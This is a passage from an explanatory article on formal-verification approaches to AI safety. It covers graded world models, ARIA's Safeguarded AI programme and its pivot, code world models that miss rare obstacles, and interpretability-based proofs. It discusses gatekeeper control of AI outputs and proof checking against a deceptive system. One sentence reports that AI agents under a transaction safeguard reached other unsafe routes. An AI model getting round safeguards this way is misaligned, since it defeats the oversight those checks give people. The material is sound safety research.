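Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The last column adds who would choose the abstraction.

| Level | World model | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | nobody explicitly |
| 1 | a trained simulator that people cannot read | a learner |
| 2 | a learned distribution over causal models, tested against models that people have made | a learner, with spot checks |
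| 3 | causal models that experts have audited in full | experts, or a learner under their review |
| 4 | models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | experts or AI systems, with a proof checker |
| 5 | none; the specification must hold in every possible world | nobody has to |

A "sound abstraction" is again an over-approximation, here of the physical laws. Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. This seems too high, since experts wrote the scanner model for the racing car without deriving it from physics, and it left out reflective surfaces.

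For systems that deal with people, economies or ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write an accurate model by hand. They suggest that language models could write it as a program. This approach would reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the program. Another option is to learn a probability distribution over many candidate theories, so that the verifier can account for the uncertainty.

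They grade the other two parts, the specification and the verifier, the same way. Specifications run from none at all (Level 0) to a complete account of everything humans might want in any context (Level 7). The hand-written safety properties in the studies of small controllers are at Level 3. Verifiers run from Level 0 to Level 10, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. Katz and colleagues already had a Level 9 result for VerticalCAS, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, so the verifier for a small controller can already be near the top of its scale. A general AI system needs a verifier that works on a far larger network, as well as a far broader world model and specification.

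### The argument for proof and its critics

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who helped write the paper, had made a bolder case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), whose subtitle calls proof "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Their central point is that nobody has to trust whoever finds a proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it, even though finding it may take superhuman ability. A correct checker would reject any supposed proof of a false theorem, even from a very intelligent system that could deceive human testers.

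Tegmark and Omohundro propose that powerful AI systems write programs together with proofs, and that people run only programs whose proofs pass a check. They would also use AI tools to convert what neural networks have learned into ordinary code. They want guarantees for sensors, memory and processors too, because attackers have broken into verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. For example, a device would erase its secret keys if someone tampered with it.

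A proof checker confirms only the theorem as written, and a theorem about harm in the world includes a world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model behind it, and that the most feared threats, such as engineered pathogens or the manipulation of people, are too complex to model adequately. Even with a good model, nobody could measure the initial state of a human body or a society precisely enough to use it.

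Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and readable. They would instead give each person a set of possible behaviours and require a proof that covers all of them. This works if the property being proved hardly depends on what people do, as with the approval step for payments.

For a chatbot, the same approach makes "nobody comes to harm" impossible to prove, because some user could cause harm after any answer, including a refusal. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann suggests bounding the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Harm that would have occurred anyway no longer counts against the chatbot. But the model has to predict what the user would have done without the chatbot, so it again needs an account of human behaviour.

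**Biology and initial conditions.** Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. They would infer such facts from data and include the remaining uncertainty in the guarantee. In their simplest example, the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in the real world with probability at least

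(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is 99 percent for 10 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. To keep the risk over 1,000 steps at 0.1 percent, ε has to be about one in a million. Supporting that figure with 95 percent confidence by observation alone would take about three million steps without an error. It would also require future steps to resemble the observed ones, the same assumption that made testing unsatisfactory. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest short deployments with a new verification before each one, which keeps n small but still leaves someone to justify ε.

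They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, accurate world models must be possible. However, an attacker's model has to be accurate only for one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every possible plan.

Proponents' most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outsiders can challenge them. This advantage applies only to assumptions that someone thought to write down. An audit of the racing car's scanner model would have missed the reflective surfaces unless an auditor happened to think of them.

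Engineers often replace a vague term such as "harm" with something measurable. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the substitute may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a capable system optimises for the substitute. They hope that AI systems will help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates give different results. For example, if one rule forbids a household robot to leave a lit stove unattended and another allows it for five minutes, a comparison would find that they differ when the robot leaves for four minutes. It would not find the danger of a dish towel on the burner, because neither rule mentions it.

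### Proving less

The strongest reply is to restrict the claims. Dalrymple and colleagues list tasks that need neither a complex specification nor a complex world model: computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. Login is easy to model because engineers design digital hardware to behave like a simple discrete model, but nobody designed cells to do so.

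For a DNA synthesiser, "the machine never makes a sequence on this list" is a property of software and hardware. A proof of it does not cover dangerous sequences that are missing from the list. Dalrymple and colleagues give a more ambitious example, "the machine never makes a sequence that could be used to harm people". Proving that requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

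Narrow guarantees also leave a general agent other ways to cause harm. An agent that cannot bypass a login could persuade an employee to reveal a password, and the login would still meet its specification. Dantas and colleagues report a related problem with agents that handle customer transactions. A safeguard blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

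### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. Under the original 2024 plan, powerful AI would be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checked its outputs against a world model and a specification. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would develop quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses, including energy networks and clinical trials.

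In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised machine learning, and later moved the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were likely to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA also dropped a planned second funding round for systems that control physical processes. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in the revised plan of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

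According to the programme overview for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight new projects share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In the funding call, ARIA asks teams to prove key security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will attack the results.

The programme runs until the end of 2027, and most of what it has produced so far is groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many theoretical projects, some of them finished, on languages for describing world models, specifications and proofs. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. In early December 2026, ARIA's overview named no AI system in use with the kind of guarantee first envisaged.

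The change moves the programme towards systems that people can model well. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so it is not evidence that broader guarantees are impossible. Ammann still hopes to extend the programme to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

Proofs about software have become much easier to produce. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a team that used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents took four weeks to prove key security properties of the messaging app's compiled code, while humans wrote 26,000 lines. Someone still has to decide which properties to prove. The zlib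 property, for example, does not show that files get smaller, because it would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

### World models written as code

Language models can already write world models as programs, called code world models. The language model writes a simulator that fits recorded runs of the real system, and a planner searches the simulator for good actions. The usual acceptance test is whether the simulator reproduces the recordings. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examines what this test can miss.

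One experiment has a cart on a straight line. There is a small reward on the left and a large one on the right, but a wall blocks the way to the large one. The recorded runs use random actions, so the cart seldom gets as far as the wall. If a single run touches the wall with probability r, then N independent runs all miss it with probability exactly

(1 − r)ᴺ.

Depending on where the wall stands, r ranges from 0.317 down to 0.0024. The formula gives these probabilities that no recording contains the wall:

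| Recorded runs | Nearest wall (r = 0.317) | Farthest wall (r = 0.0024) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 98% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 79% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 9% |

A simulator without the wall then passes the test perfectly, because it is exact everywhere else. The planner drives the cart to the right and gets stuck at the wall in every episode, losing nearly all the reward it could have earned. This happens however rarely the wall appears in the recordings, because the planner looks for the largest reward and the simulator wrongly shows it as reachable. In another experiment, with obstacles in two dimensions, random actions did better than the planner in all 100 paired comparisons. A verifier given the simulator without the wall could prove that the cart reaches the large reward, but the proof would be valid only for the simulator.

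Testing the simulator on new recordings helps because the test runs add to the runs used to write it. For the farthest wall, the probability of missing the wall is 79 percent with 100 runs for writing the simulator, and falls to 62 percent with another 100 for testing it. Getting it below 5 percent takes 1,247 runs in total.

When the recordings did include contact with the obstacle, the result depended on the obstacle's shape. For obstacles that a single threshold describes, such as the wall, OpenAI's GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. For regions in a plane, such as a disc, no language model succeeded in any of 156 attempts. Most often they wrote a threshold on one coordinate, which is the wrong kind of predicate for such a region. When Aguilar Martín supplied the region's form and location, the model found the missing constant in all 20 trials.

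Newer models may find the disc, but no learner can infer an obstacle from recordings that do not contain it, so the formula for missed obstacles applies to every learner. Because the simulator is readable code, an expert who knows about the wall can notice that it is missing. This is the purpose of the audit at Level 3. A language model can also add an obstacle from its general knowledge, but it may be wrong. Five simulators contained an invented obstacle that was consistent with their recordings.

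A cautious world model would allow any outcome in places the recordings never reached. The proof that the cart reaches the large reward would then fail, which would be a useful warning. But for a general agent that often meets new situations, such a model would make most proofs fail.

### Abstractions of the AI itself

A proof about a general AI system also needs a manageable description of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that, in some domains, the system will be harder to describe than the world. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its outputs, could supply such a description.

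In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest number in a list, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

A simplified version shows how understanding a network shortens the proof. There are about 16.8 million lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the most direct proof runs the network on every one. Suppose an analyst discovers that the correct answer's lead over the others is a sum of three contributions, each of which depends only on the largest number and one of the other three. There are at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 such pairs, and if the contribution is positive for every pair, the network is right on every list. The proof merges all lists that share a pair, and the analyst's understanding of the network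 determines which lists to merge.

Real networks follow such patterns only approximately, so the proof must allow for the worst possible deviation. A wrong explanation makes the bound loose but never false, much as poorly chosen predicates make a proof fail. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding. They also found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that small deviations with no recognisable structure add up as they pass through the network.

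Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with only 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. Both studies used networks with a single layer of the kind under examination, so they show that the principle works but not that it extends to large language models. The proofs also concern accuracy on a defined set of inputs, and proving a claim about harm would still require a world model.

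Interpretability researchers often use causal abstraction to test an explanation of a network. They write a simple algorithm and a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. Then they replace part of the network's internal state with the same part from a run on a different input, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter, Julian Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm, so passing this test means little. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all.

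A flexible map from a network's internal states to labels can do a computation that the network does not. Suppose a network passes a number from 0 to 99 through its layers unchanged. A map can label each of the 100 internal states as "divisible by 7" or "not divisible by 7". The labels are correct even though the network has not divided anything. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which take weighted sums. This assumes that networks store information linearly, and a linear map can miss anything stored another way.

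Proof length offers a partial safeguard, because a compact proof has to include the map's computations. In the example, checking 100 separate labels takes as many steps as checking all 100 inputs, so the explanation does not shorten the proof.
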